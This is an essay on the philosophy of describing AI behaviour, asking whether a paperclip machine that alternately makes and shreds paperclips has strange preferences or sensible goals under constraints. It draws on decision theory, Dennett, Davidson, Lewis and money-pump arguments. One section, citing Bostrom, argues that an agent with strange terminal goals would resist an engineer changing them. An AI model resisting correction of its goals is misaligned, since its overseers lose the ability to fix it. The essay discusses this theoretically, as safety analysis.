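# Strange preferences or a rational agent under odd constraints: two ways to describe an AI that behaves oddly

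## The two descriptions and the terms they use

An artificial agent sometimes does things that seem to make no sense. One explanation is that the agent has sensible goals but something gets in its way, such as a missing tool, a false belief, too little time to think or a faulty arm. Another is that nothing gets in its way and it wants odd things. Economists and philosophers face the same choice when they explain odd behavior in people.

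Consider a machine that makes paperclips on odd-numbered days of the month and destroys them on even-numbered days, an example adapted from a 2013 online exchange about the goals of AI systems. Under the constrained-agent description, the machine wants paperclips to exist, but some limit makes it work against that goal on even days. Under the strange-preference description, the machine wants paperclips made on odd days and destroyed on even days, for no further reason, and it fully achieves this.

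The machine may also have no goals, for example if someone simply wired a press and a shredder to a clock. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to calculate how likely this is. It describes a system as a "device" by specifying directly which output follows which input, and as an "agent" by specifying the function that the system optimises. The method gives the two classes equal probability at the start, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate from the system's behaviour how probable it is that the system is an agent. In one version, each extra bit of length halves a description's initial weight, so shorter descriptions start with an advantage.

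A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo looks more like an agent, because its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. From the little we know of it so far, the paperclip machine is a borderline case too. If it found new wire suppliers when the old ones failed and rented a furnace when the shredder jammed, the list of its inputs and outputs would grow very long, but its goal would still fit on one line.

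Another way to find out is to change what the machine's actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will still switch it on in the cold. Likewise, if an engineer swapped the cables to the press and the shredder, a timer would keep sending the same commands and destroy paperclips on odd days. An agent that learned of the swap would change its commands. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) the same way, because these usually adapt only during training.

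### Preferences, utilities and policies

Both agent descriptions use the same terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent prefers X to Y. A terminal preference, or core preference, is a preference for something for its own sake. An instrumental preference is a preference for something because it leads to something else the agent wants. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a person who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. The preference for her survival is terminal, and the preference for giving penicillin is instrumental. If the person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would stop wanting to give it but would still want her to survive. So a machine that buys wire one week and sells it the next may have had the same goal throughout.

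A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the simplest version only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a function exists only if the preferences are complete (the agent can rank any two outcomes, ties included) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). Preferences that meet formal conditions like these are called coherent. If a machine prefers 300 paperclips to 200, and 200 to 100, it must also prefer 300 to 100. Otherwise its preferences run in a circle, and some philosophers think a trader could exploit that for money.

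Two utility functions can rank the paperclip machine's options very differently. Suppose it starts with an empty shelf on the morning of the 1st and can make or destroy up to 100 paperclips a day. We look only at the first two days.

| What the machine does | Utility = paperclips on the shelf at the end | Utility = paperclips made on the odd day + paperclips destroyed on the even day |
|---|---|---|
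| Makes on both days | 200 | 100 |
| Makes, then destroys | 0 | 200 |
| Idles, then makes | 100 | 0 |

Both columns rank the options completely and transitively. Alternation comes last in one and first in the other.

A policy is the rule that says what a system does in every situation. Kenton and colleagues build it from decision rules, each of which maps the information available at a decision to a choice. Orseau and colleagues also allow for chance, so a policy gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and outputs. An observer who watches the machine for a month sees only the part of its policy that says "Run the press on odd days and the shredder on even days." The full policy also covers what the machine would do if the shredder jammed, the calendar was wrong or a stranger offered it free paperclips, whether or not any of these ever happens.

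That leaves rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed how AI researchers use the word and found no single agreed definition. The two descriptions of the paperclip machine need only a thin sense of it: an agent is rational if it chooses what best serves its preferences, given its beliefs. In the usual formal version, the agent takes each possible outcome of an action, multiplies the outcome's utility by its probability given the action, and adds up the results:

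EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

In the penicillin example, survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0. The sister survives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not, so giving the drug has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.3, and a rational agent gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents choosing by expected utility as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

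The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and pours from a bottle that actually holds petrol. Her intention to mix and drink it coheres with her desire and her false belief that the bottle holds gin, even though the drink will do her no good. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gives an example of a strange desire, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this man is irrational, but says the man could be excellent at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

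### Four kinds of constraint

A constraint is a limit on what an agent can do, know, compute or control, as opposed to what it wants. Even if the paperclip machine simply wants as many paperclips as possible, any of these limits could make it alternate.

The limit may be on the available actions. Suppose the owner locks the press on even days, and the control panel then accepts only two commands, "shred slowly" and "shred fast". The machine picks "shred slowly" because it is the better of the two. An observer who never saw the panel would record that the machine destroys paperclips every other day.

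False information can also explain odd behavior. If a scanner malfunctions on even days and reports every finished paperclip as defective, the machine melts down the supposed rejects to recover the wire for good ones. Like the drinker with the petrol, it acts sensibly on a false belief, because it expects to end up with more good paperclips.

When the constraint is computation, the machine has the facts but cannot work out in time what follows from them. For example, another program might take up most of the processor on even days, so the machine falls back on a rule of thumb and empties its output bin into the shredder whenever the bin is full. This rule works well for offcuts but badly for paperclips. A full calculation would reveal the mistake, but only after the shredder had run. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list the term "calculative rationality" for an agent like this, which would eventually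 find the best choice, possibly too late to use it.

Even so, the machine may have the best program that its hardware allows. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if, roughly, its program solves the optimisation problem set by its architecture and environment. A machine that shreds good paperclips every other day could meet that standard if no other program for the same processor would do better overall.

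Constraints on control take effect after the agent chooses, so it can choose one action and end up doing another. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way one time in four. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese therefore chooses right every time, but it lands on the left in a quarter of the trials. Someone who recorded only where it landed might conclude that it didn't always want cheese.

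In the paperclip machine, the equivalent of the ice could be a faulty relay that sends the "make" signal to the shredder on even days. If the relay only swaps the two signals, a machine that finds out can send "destroy" on even days and get its paperclips. The alternation lasts only if the relay sends every signal to the shredder on even days, or if the machine never learns of the swap. The second case also involves a limit on information, and real cases will often mix kinds of constraint in this way.

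### Why the choice of description matters

Explanations that fit the same month of records can give quite different forecasts. Suppose the shredder breaks on the 14th. A machine with the strange preference will repair it or look for a furnace, because the 14th is a day for destroying paperclips. A machine with the faulty relay has no reason to repair the shredder and, if it understood the fault, might have broken the shredder itself. A machine run by a timer will still send current to the dead motor. The machine with the bad scanner is harder to distinguish from the first, since it too will look for a furnace, to melt the paperclips it has misread as defective. It will stop once someone convinces it that the paperclips are good, but that would not stop a machine that wants them destroyed.

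What counts as a repair also depends on the description. An engineer can repair a constrained agent by unlocking the press, recalibrating the scanner, freeing the processor or replacing the relay, without changing the agent's preferences. An agent with a strange preference has no such fault to fix, so the engineer would have to change what it wants. Confusing the two can make matters worse, because a machine that wants paperclips destroyed on even days will destroy them more efficiently with better sensors and a faster processor.

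The two descriptions also differ on whether the system would cooperate with the engineer. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals (his term for what terminal preferences aim at) if it still has those goals later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. An agent also tends to have an instrumental reason to seek better reasoning, which usually helps it get whatever it wants. A paperclip machine that is a constrained agent should therefore generally welcome the engineer, while one with the strange preference should resist any attempt to change what it wants, at least if it is capable enough to understand what the engineer is doing.

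Bostrom allows exceptions on both sides. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible to others, or because it has a goal about which goals to have. It might also turn down an improvement to its reasoning that would use more resources than it would gain. In the bad scanner case, a machine that wants paperclips has good reason to want an accurate scanner, but on an even day it has no reason yet to think that its scanner is wrong, so the engineer may have to persuade it that the repair is needed.

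## The case for assuming rationality and calling the preferences strange

The 2013 exchange behind the paperclip machine took place under an online essay about superintelligent AI. The essayist was responding to the common reassurance that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what its makers meant, and so would do it. The essayist compared such an AI to a genie that grants a wish with terrible results. The genie might have understood the wish perfectly well and had other goals, though people tend to suppose that it was too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to fulfil it, or spiteful.

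Explaining the genie's bad outcome by stupidity or weakness, which are constraints, assumes that the genie has decent goals but can't carry them out. In the discussion, the essayist proposed the opposite assumption as a general rule for AI systems that are not persons. Under this rule, we assume that the system is rational and, if it does something crazy, conclude that it has crazy terminal preferences. The essayist gave the paperclip machine as an example and said that it has no sane mind inside it struggling against bad wiring.

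### The argument step by step

The essayist made the argument in pieces, over several comments. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. What matters about an AI is its effect on the world. Its inner experience, if it has any, makes no difference to whether the paperclips survive.
2. An AI's preferences are therefore the things it tends to bring about, whatever it "has in mind" and whatever it believes its preferences to be.
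3. "Tends" covers situations that never happen. A system prefers Z if, across the environments that someone could have put it in, the future would on average contain more Z the larger and more direct the influence of the system's distinguishing features.
4. Irrationality is a mismatch between the goals that an agent feels or would endorse and the goals that its behaviour serves.
5. For an AI that is not a person, nobody needs to know about felt or endorsed goals.
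6. That leaves only one set of goals, so the behaviour has nothing to fall short of. Odd behaviour is evidence of odd preferences.

The second step grew out of a dispute about whether a muddled goal would make an AI harmless. One commenter gave the example of a machine whose goal is for everything to be painted red and everything to be painted blue. The essayist replied that this is not a goal, since no event could fulfil it. A powerful machine with that instruction would still do something, and what it did would matter to the people living near it. The commenter accepted this, but noted that if "goal" is used this way, no system can ever have an incoherent goal. That is true, and it makes the second step a definition, which no observation of any machine could count against.

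Another commenter thought that a goal should at least be a way of comparing possible events. This correction is compatible with the argument, because a utility function compares outcomes in this way. The essayist could say that an AI's preferences are the ranking of outcomes that its influence tends to serve.

The third step doesn't always lead to the conclusion the essayist wanted. One example is the version of the paperclip machine whose owner locks the press on even days. The lock is part of the environment, so the definition also covers environments without a lock. In those, the machine makes paperclips every day, and the more influence it has, the more paperclips there are. By the essayist's definition, this machine prefers paperclips, and its shredding is not a sign of a strange preference.

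The faulty relay, which sends every signal to the shredder on even days, is harder to classify. Suppose the machine can't repair it. If the relay is one of the machine's distinguishing features, the machine tends to destroy paperclips on even days in every environment. If the relay is part of the environment, the machine simply wants paperclips. So the definition counts an oddity as a strange preference only if it stays with the machine across environments, and someone has to decide beforehand what belongs to the machine. The essayist accepted that this boundary can move, and that for some purposes part of the environment might count as part of the AI.

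### Revealed and ideal-self preferences

The fourth and fifth steps rest on a contrast between two theories of mind. In the first, all minds are equally rational, and strange or irregular behaviour shows strange preferences. These are revealed preferences, which economists usually infer from choices that people actually make. The essayist also included choices in situations that never arise. In the second, an agent has a "true self", and its behaviour may fail to express what that self wants.

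The essayist defined the second kind, the ideal-self preferences, by imagining first that a person's conscious desires had perfect control over everything the person can consciously control, and then that those desires were the ones the person's ideal self would prefer on reflection. The ideal self is a compromise between keeping as much as possible of the person's present psychology and improving the person's understanding of themselves and the world.

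Suppose a woman sets her alarm every evening for six the next morning so that she can go running, then turns it off when it rings. An observer who looks for revealed preferences will describe her as a rational agent who wants one thing at night and another at dawn, or who has a single preference that specifies times. Described this way, she looks much like the paperclip machine. The essayist remarked that human revealed preferences are generally extremely convoluted and consistent only if they mention times. An observer who looks for ideal-self preferences will ask whether her wish to run survives reflection. If it does, she fails each morning by turning off the alarm. If she realises that she only wanted to impress a colleague and drops the idea, setting the alarm was the mistake.

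The essayist kept the second theory for humans because people value the desires they feel, especially those that are stable under reflection, above their unconscious dispositions, and want to act on those desires. A friend who knew only the runner's revealed preferences would have no reason to help her get up. Nobody wants to help a paperclip machine live up to its ideals in this way, so the first theory is enough for the machine.

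This justifies treating people and machines differently by appeal to what we care about, not to any difference in how they work. Someone who did care about a machine's unfulfilled goals could apply the second theory to it. Restricting the claim to AI systems that are not persons already concedes this for those that are. Engineers also have a use for the second theory, because if a slow processor makes the machine fall back on a bad rule of thumb, they will want to know what it would do with a faster one. The essayist's definition varies the environment and holds the machine's distinguishing features fixed, so it doesn't cover changes to the machine itself. Yet the essay was about AI that improves its own software, and we should expect such an AI to change in this way.

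### Volcanoes and the length of a message

Saying that a system wants something is useful when the system is too complicated for us to follow its workings but we can still predict where it will end up. Biologists sometimes talk about evolution this way, though evolution has no mind. One commenter objected that if a system's goals are whatever it tends to bring about, then volcanoes and protons have goals too, and it is hard to see what intelligence has to do with having goals. The essayist agreed that one can describe an earthquake or a single particle as having preferences, but this isn't useful because an equally simple explanation also shows the physical mechanism.

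The essayist turned to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for a more exact rule. Yudkowsky had written about how an observer recognises intelligence, using the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov as his example. A weaker player can't predict Kasparov's moves but can predict that Kasparov will win. In general, someone who knows what a powerful mind prefers can predict that events will move towards what it prefers, without knowing the route.

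The difficulty with assuming rationality is that an observer can always invent a preference afterwards to fit the behavior. Suppose thirty coin flips come up in some irregular order. There are 2³⁰ possible orders, about a billion, so it takes 30 bits to record which one occurred. Someone might claim that an invisible mind wanted exactly this order. Describing what the mind wanted takes the same 30 bits, and claiming that the mind exists takes more, so the explanation is longer than the record of the flips.

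In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky gave a criterion for when it helps to treat a system as pursuing a goal. Suppose you have to send someone a complete description of what the system will do. Treating it as pursuing a goal helps only if beginning with what the system wants and how powerful it is makes the whole message shorter, including that opening statement.

Yudkowsky added that describing a system by its goals is justified only if no description without goals is better. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to come up heads adds nothing. The goal description is better when someone can disturb the system enough to make its intermediate steps unpredictable, while its final result stays predictable within a narrow range. If nobody knows the preferences in advance, the observer has to use some of the evidence to infer them, then use them to infer how powerful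 the system is, and then predict further events from both. The gain in accuracy has to be large enough to justify assuming a mind with unknown preferences.

The same essay contains a way of measuring that power. One counts the outcomes that the system would have liked at least as much as the one it got, and compares them with all the outcomes that were possible:

power in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

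The measure depends heavily on which preference one starts from. Suppose the paperclip machine starts with an empty shelf and, on each of ten days, either makes 100 paperclips or destroys up to 100, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. The machine alternates, starting with a day of making. If it wants paperclips made on odd days and destroyed on even days, only the actual pattern satisfies it fully, and its power is log₂(1,024 ÷ 1) = 10 bits. If it wants as many paperclips as possible on the shelf at the end, the actual pattern leaves the shelf empty, which is the worst possible result. All 1,024 patterns are therefore at least as good, and its power is log₂(1,024 ÷ 1,024) = 0 bits.

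So an observer who assumes the machine is competent will conclude that its preference is strange, while one who assumes its preference is ordinary will find no competence. One commenter made the general point that a system's effects can be evidence of what it wants if we assume it is competent, evidence of its competence if we assume we know what it wants, or a little of both.

The message-length criterion deals well with volcanoes but is much less help in choosing between the two descriptions of the paperclip machine. "It wants paperclips" is a shorter opening than "it wants paperclips made on odd days and destroyed on even days", but the sender who uses it must then explain the shredding by adding that a relay sends every signal to the shredder on even days. Both messages have to mention the even days, one as part of the goal and the other as part of the fault, and there is no obvious reason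 why one message should be much longer than the other.

### Whether a preference is something inside the machine

The commenter who had brought up volcanoes also thought the essayist had confused preferences with their effects. The commenter imagined two machines that paint everything blue. Someone then installs a button that alters all human brains so that everything looks blue to people. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. If the first machine keeps adapting to all sorts of changes so that as many things as possible look blue to people, it seems to have that as its goal. The second machine paints things blue, but the commenter wasn't sure it had a goal at all.

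The essayist agreed that the first machine has a constant terminal goal and that only its instrumental goals change, from painting to pressing the button. We should say that a machine's terminal goals change only if no simple terminal goal explains the changes in its behavior. The essayist also warned that the contrast between the two machines shows how flexible they are but is no evidence about what either of them feels.

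The commenter, however, saw a preference as a state inside the system that causes the effects and exists even if it never gets the chance to cause any. The essayist had mentioned an AI that builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of energy collectors around a star. Such an AI could be said to want to surround the Sun, or to want to surround the Sun if there is one. The essayist thought the choice was mostly a matter of convenience, since the Sun is there anyway. The commenter replied that one could look for evidence, because what the AI would do in a place with no Sun doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. An AI with the first preference would start making a Sun there, and an AI with the second would not.

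The commenter has the stronger argument, because the essayist's definition covers environments that the AI will never meet, including one without a Sun. The two preferences are different dispositions, and there is a fact about which one the AI has, even if nobody can carry out the test.

The essayist's remaining point is about where the preference is. An AI may well contain a representation of its own preferences, if only to avoid changing them by accident. The essayist regarded this representation as a map of the preferences, which might themselves be a complicated causal process that depends partly on the surroundings or oscillates over time. The commenter answered that if an AI uses the map to correct its own drift, the map must match some mechanism in the AI, and that this mechanism is a good candidate for the preference. The essayist instead compared preferences to a centre of gravity.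 Engineers can calculate with a ring's centre of gravity, but it lies in the empty space in the middle, so nobody would find it by taking the ring apart.

Both sides had in mind a robot from *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The robot scans the scene with a camera as it rolls forward and fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough. People watching it will say it is trying to rid the world of blue things. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot fires through the hologram again and again and never fires at the projector. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens on its camera, it shoots at yellow things and makes no attempt to remove the lens. Alexander concluded that the robot is just carrying out its program, and that the goal of minimising blue exists only in the minds of the people watching.

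The essayist observed that someone determined to treat the robot as perfectly rational can either attribute to it one stable and very complicated preference, with clauses about lenses and holograms, or say that its preferences changed when the lens went on and are now partly in the lens. Neither description is attractive under the message-length criterion, because the robot's program is shorter than either. The essayist expected a highly intelligent AI to differ because it responds to changes in its surroundings in a vastly more complicated way, so no short program would be available to replace the talk of goals.

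Complexity alone can't make that difference. Imagine the same robot with a million rules of the form "if the camera shows this, do that", collected from a thousand programmers who never spoke to one another. Any description that predicted its behaviour would be long, whether it began with the robot's mechanism or its preferences. Assuming rationality is useful for an AI only if the AI steers events towards something an observer can state briefly. The essayist predicted that capable systems would do so, and later researchers have tried to test that prediction.

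### A goal that the machine can't read yet

A different commenter defended something close to the constrained-agent description. An AI with limited resources won't make the best decisions, and there may be no goal that summarises the decisions it does make. It may still have a fixed ranking of outcomes and get better at following it. In such a system the goal and the behaviour are separate, and it can be hard to infer either from the other.

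As an extreme case, the commenter imagined an AI whose goal is encrypted and takes an enormous amount of computation to decrypt. The AI works only on the decryption until it finishes, then pursues the goal. Someone who wants to know the long-term consequences of building this AI would learn more from the encrypted file than from anything else in the design, even though the file has no influence on what the AI is trying to make happen until it is decrypted. The commenter added that the universe might not contain enough resources to finish the decryption, in which case the goal would never affect anything.

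At first the essayist replied that preferences are dispositions and so needn't show in actual behaviour. This reply fails because no ordinary environment would let the AI decrypt its goal quickly, so its dispositions in those environments are as uninformative as its behaviour. The essayist then declined to count a sufficiently well-encrypted goal as a preference. Otherwise any lump of matter would be an encrypted preference, since we can always imagine some AI that would extract instructions from it. If engineers built a batch of AIs and one contained a copy of *The Wind in the Willows* in place of the component that held the others' goals, we could call the book that AI's encrypted preference, but we would have no good reason to.

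This is a fair answer about the book, because neither that AI nor anything much like it would ever read the book as a set of instructions. But it doesn't cover an AI that is halfway through decrypting its goal and will finish in ten years. The essayist meant to exclude only goals that neither the AI nor its close relatives in similar situations would ever unlock, so this AI keeps its preference. A twin with a different encrypted goal might do exactly the same things for those ten years, such as buying processors and guarding its power supply, and an observer who knew only what the two did in that time would give them the same preferences. The correct description is that each has a definite goal but can't act on it yet because its computation is limited. The essayist wanted to avoid describing AI systems this way.

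### Older arguments for presuming rationality

Philosophers were defending the presumption of rationality before these discussions of AI began, as a condition for ascribing beliefs and desires to anything. Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) is about someone who tries to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can find out which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. But whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and at the start the interpreter knows neither. Davidson proposed assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, by the interpreter's standards, and working out the meanings from there. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. The observer of the paperclip machine also has to work out two unknowns, its preferences and its competence, from one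 set of data, its behavior.

Davidson argued that if no interpretation of a creature makes its beliefs largely consistent and true, there is no reason to say that it has beliefs. He therefore saw charity as a requirement of interpretation, not as a kindness or a guess that most people are sensible. In *Mental Events* (1970) he compared this requirement with one for measuring length. We can't assign lengths to things unless "longer than" is transitive. If someone reported that rod A was longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, we would suspect the measurements rather than conclude that the rods had circular lengths. Davidson held that preferences, too, must fit a largely coherent pattern before we can ascribe them at all. He allowed for local failures, such as acting against one's own better judgement, as long as the surrounding pattern is rational.

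In a 1974 paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and want to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. One of the principles Lewis proposed is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which is very nearly the essayist's rule. But he also proposed another principle, which he called "charity" after Davidson, that we should take Karl to have the beliefs and desires he ought to have, allowing for his evidence and upbringing.

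This second principle counts against attributing strange preferences. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis said we should presume that a person has a basic desire to live long. We should not presume a basic desire to live long unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Both desires might fit everything the person does, but Lewis thought the second was a worse interpretation because its content is so unnatural. Davidson had a similar view, and wrote in *Mental Events* that we look for a theory on which the other person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

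So Davidson and Lewis support only half of the essayist's rule. They presume that the agent is rational and that it wants recognisable things, while the essayist keeps only the first presumption. Interpreters can expect other people to want food, safety and company because people have similar bodies and a common history, but an AI need not have either. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any final goal could go with almost any level of intelligence, and anyone who agrees has little reason to expect an AI to want ordinary things. But Bostrom's claim is about what AI systems could want, and it doesn't follow from the conditions for ascribing beliefs and desires.

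Daniel Dennett's position is closest to that of the essayist, who borrowed his vocabulary. *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One can take the physical stance and work out what will happen from the state of its circuits. One can take the design stance and assume it will work as its designers intended. Or one can take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, asking what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will make the best move. Dennett also addressed the volcano objection. *True Believers* (1981) considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world, believes it is already there, and therefore keeps still. The description fits, but it yields no predictions that people couldn't have made without it.

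Yet in the same essay Dennett argued that ascribing a bizarre or harmful desire requires a special story, just as ascribing a false belief does. Someone who takes the intentional stance starts by ascribing the most basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort. By that standard, we couldn't ascribe a love of even-day shredding to the paperclip machine just because it would make the machine's behaviour rational. We would also need to explain the desire, perhaps by an odd instruction from the machine's owner or a quirk in its training.

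In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981), Stephen Stich attacked the presumption of rationality. He objected that we easily ascribe beliefs and desires to irrational people every day. People hold beliefs that contradict one another, fail to see what follows from what they know, and make mistakes in simple sums. If the intentional stance requires ideal rationality, it isn't what we use to describe each other. If it requires only as much rationality as people actually have, Dennett has to say how much that is, and the easy method of asking what a rational agent would do no longer gives definite predictions. Stich thought that we ascribe beliefs to others according to how closely their states of mind resemble ours, which would make an irrational neighbour easy to describe because we make much the same mistakes.

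Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He used "rational" as a flexible term of approval for good thinking and declined to tie it to any formal theory. An agent could be rational without being perfectly consistent or believing everything that follows from its beliefs. He also took up an example of Stich's, in which a boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents in change. Everyone will say that the boy made a mistake and believes he gave the right change, but it is harder to say which belief led him to it. He might think that a quarter is worth 23 cents, that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that he handed over two more pennies than he did. Each of these would fit badly with other things he knows and does. Dennett thought there may be no correct answer at this level of detail. When the boy's thinking is not rational, it can't be described in terms of beliefs,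 and one has to explain the slip by how his brain works.

Stich is right that everyday practice is more tolerant than the theory, and Dennett's reply concedes a good deal to him, but the reply also creates a problem for the essayist. If irrational behaviour can mark the point where talk of beliefs and desires stops being useful, then an observer who sees a machine shred paperclips every other day need not attribute a strange preference to it. The observer can say that the machine wants paperclips, that this predicts its behaviour well on odd days, and that predicting its behaviour on even days requires looking at the wiring.

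Even if we strictly presume that an AI is rational, its odd behavior need not come from strange preferences. The machine with the bad scanner has ordinary preferences, and it is rational in the thin sense that both descriptions use, because it acts sensibly on a false belief. To rule this case out, the essayist would have to add that a capable AI would have noticed the fault in its scanner. That is plausible for a superintelligence, the essayist's subject, but much less so for an AI of ordinary ability.

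The argument therefore establishes a convention for description, a reasonable one for people who mainly want to predict what a powerful AI will do to the world. The essayist presented it in that spirit, treating preferences as useful theoretical constructs without promising that anyone would find them in the hardware or software. The essayist also acknowledged that any evidence of irrationality could equally be evidence of more complicated preferences, so an observer who follows the convention will describe every machine as rational, even one full of faults. A later proof makes this difficulty precise by showing that the same behaviour fits many different combinations of goals and failings. To learn whether a particular machine would keep shredding after an engineer replaced its relay, one would have to replace the relay or know enough about how the machine works to predict the result.

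## Whether a preference can be irrational in its structure or its content

Under the essayist's rule, an observer assumes that an odd machine is rational and concludes that it has crazy terminal preferences. This requires that a rational agent can have crazy preferences. Preferences might themselves be irrational in two ways. They might be inconsistent, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a fault of structure, and we can find it without knowing what A, B and C are. Or an agent might want something that there is no good reason to want, which is a fault of content.

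Decision theory usually criticises the structure of preferences, not their content. The philosopher John Broome calls people who take this position moderate Humeans, after David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational on its own. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that a person can't rationally hold certain preferences together. For example, someone who prefers the result of action A to the result of action B, and doesn't care about the actions themselves, can't rationally prefer B to A. Nor can anyone rationally have circular preferences.

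The essayist's rule fits moderate Humeanism well, because a moderate Humean will accept any machine with coherent preferences as rational, whatever it wants. Broome argued that nobody can stay a moderate Humean. His argument suggests that we can't criticise the structure of an agent's preferences without also judging their content.

### A money pump

Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay one cent for each swap. It starts with C and ten dollars. A trader offers it B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, then C for A and a cent. The machine accepts each offer and has C again, but only $9.97. Economists call this a money pump, and after 333 rounds the machine has C and one cent.

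Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the same example with three pizza toppings and a penny paid for each change of slice. David Manheim, in *Most Minds are Irrational*, uses only one item. His shopper prefers a candy bar to two dollars but would sell the same candy bar for one dollar, and so loses a dollar with each purchase and resale.

The trader doesn't need an opinion about whether A, B or C is worth having. The machine does badly by its own standards, because it could have refused every trade and kept both C and the ten dollars. Trading is what *There are no coherence theorems* calls a dominated strategy, because it is worse than refusing in some respect the machine cares about and better in none.

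But the pump works only under certain conditions. The machine has to consider the offers one at a time. If it saw the whole series coming, it could turn down the first offer and keep both its money and its circular preferences. It also has to regard the C it ends up with as the same thing as the C it started with. One could also argue that the machine got something for its three cents, since each swap was an improvement it thought was worth paying for. We say it lost money for nothing because we compare only the start and the end. The pump shows that the three preferences conflict, but not which one the machine should give up. Whether losses like these make real systems more coherent is a separate, empirical question.

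### How many sets of preferences are coherent

If coherent preferences were very rare, we might expect an odd machine to be incoherent rather than coherent with strange wants. Manheim calculated how rare they are in a simple case. Take k items, and suppose an agent strictly prefers one item in every pair. There are k(k−1)/2 pairs, and each can go either way, so there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible sets of preferences. A set has no cycle only if it matches some ranking of the items from best to worst, and there are k! = k × (k−1) × … × 1 rankings. The share of sets without cycles is therefore

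k! ÷ 2^(k(k−1)/2)

| Items | Possible sets of preferences | Sets without a cycle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With three items, the only incoherent sets of pairwise preferences are the cycle A over B over C over A and its reverse. With ten items, nearly every possible set contains a cycle.

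The calculation is correct, but it describes an agent that tosses a coin for every pair, and Manheim points out that people don't form preferences this way. He wouldn't believe someone who claimed to prefer an apple to a million dollars. He also admits that his choice of what to count produced the result. If he had counted only rankings, every agent would have been rational by definition. Some minds are more likely to exist than others, for example because people train AI systems to score well on something. To learn anything about real minds, we would need to know which ones are likely, and nobody has a good way of measuring that yet.

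Manheim thinks that chess is a fairer case, because nobody can avoid the problem by defining all players as perfect. He uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate that a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each of 40 turns. If only one move in 30 is the best, about one in 10^60 of the possible players makes the best move every time. Almost all the others would lose to a perfect opponent, but Manheim notes that nearly all of them would be achieving their goal if we took that goal to be losing. More generally, any program that always finishes and gives an answer succeeds if its goal was to give that answer. So the share of rational agents also depends on whether we choose the goal beforehand or infer it from what the agent does.

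### A utility function that any behaviour maximises

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point against a common argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, a very capable AI would have coherent preferences, since otherwise someone could exploit it. It would therefore act like an agent that maximises expected utility and pursues its goals relentlessly. Shah replied that anything maximises some utility function.

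He showed this by assigning utility to whole histories instead of to results such as the number of paperclips on a shelf. A history is the complete record of what the system has observed and done so far. For any history h and any next action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise

and add up the values over time. Over thirty days with one action a day, the paperclip machine scores 30 by alternating exactly as it does. If it ever did anything else, it would score at most 29. It therefore maximises this utility function perfectly, and so would any other machine with a utility function constructed from its own policy.

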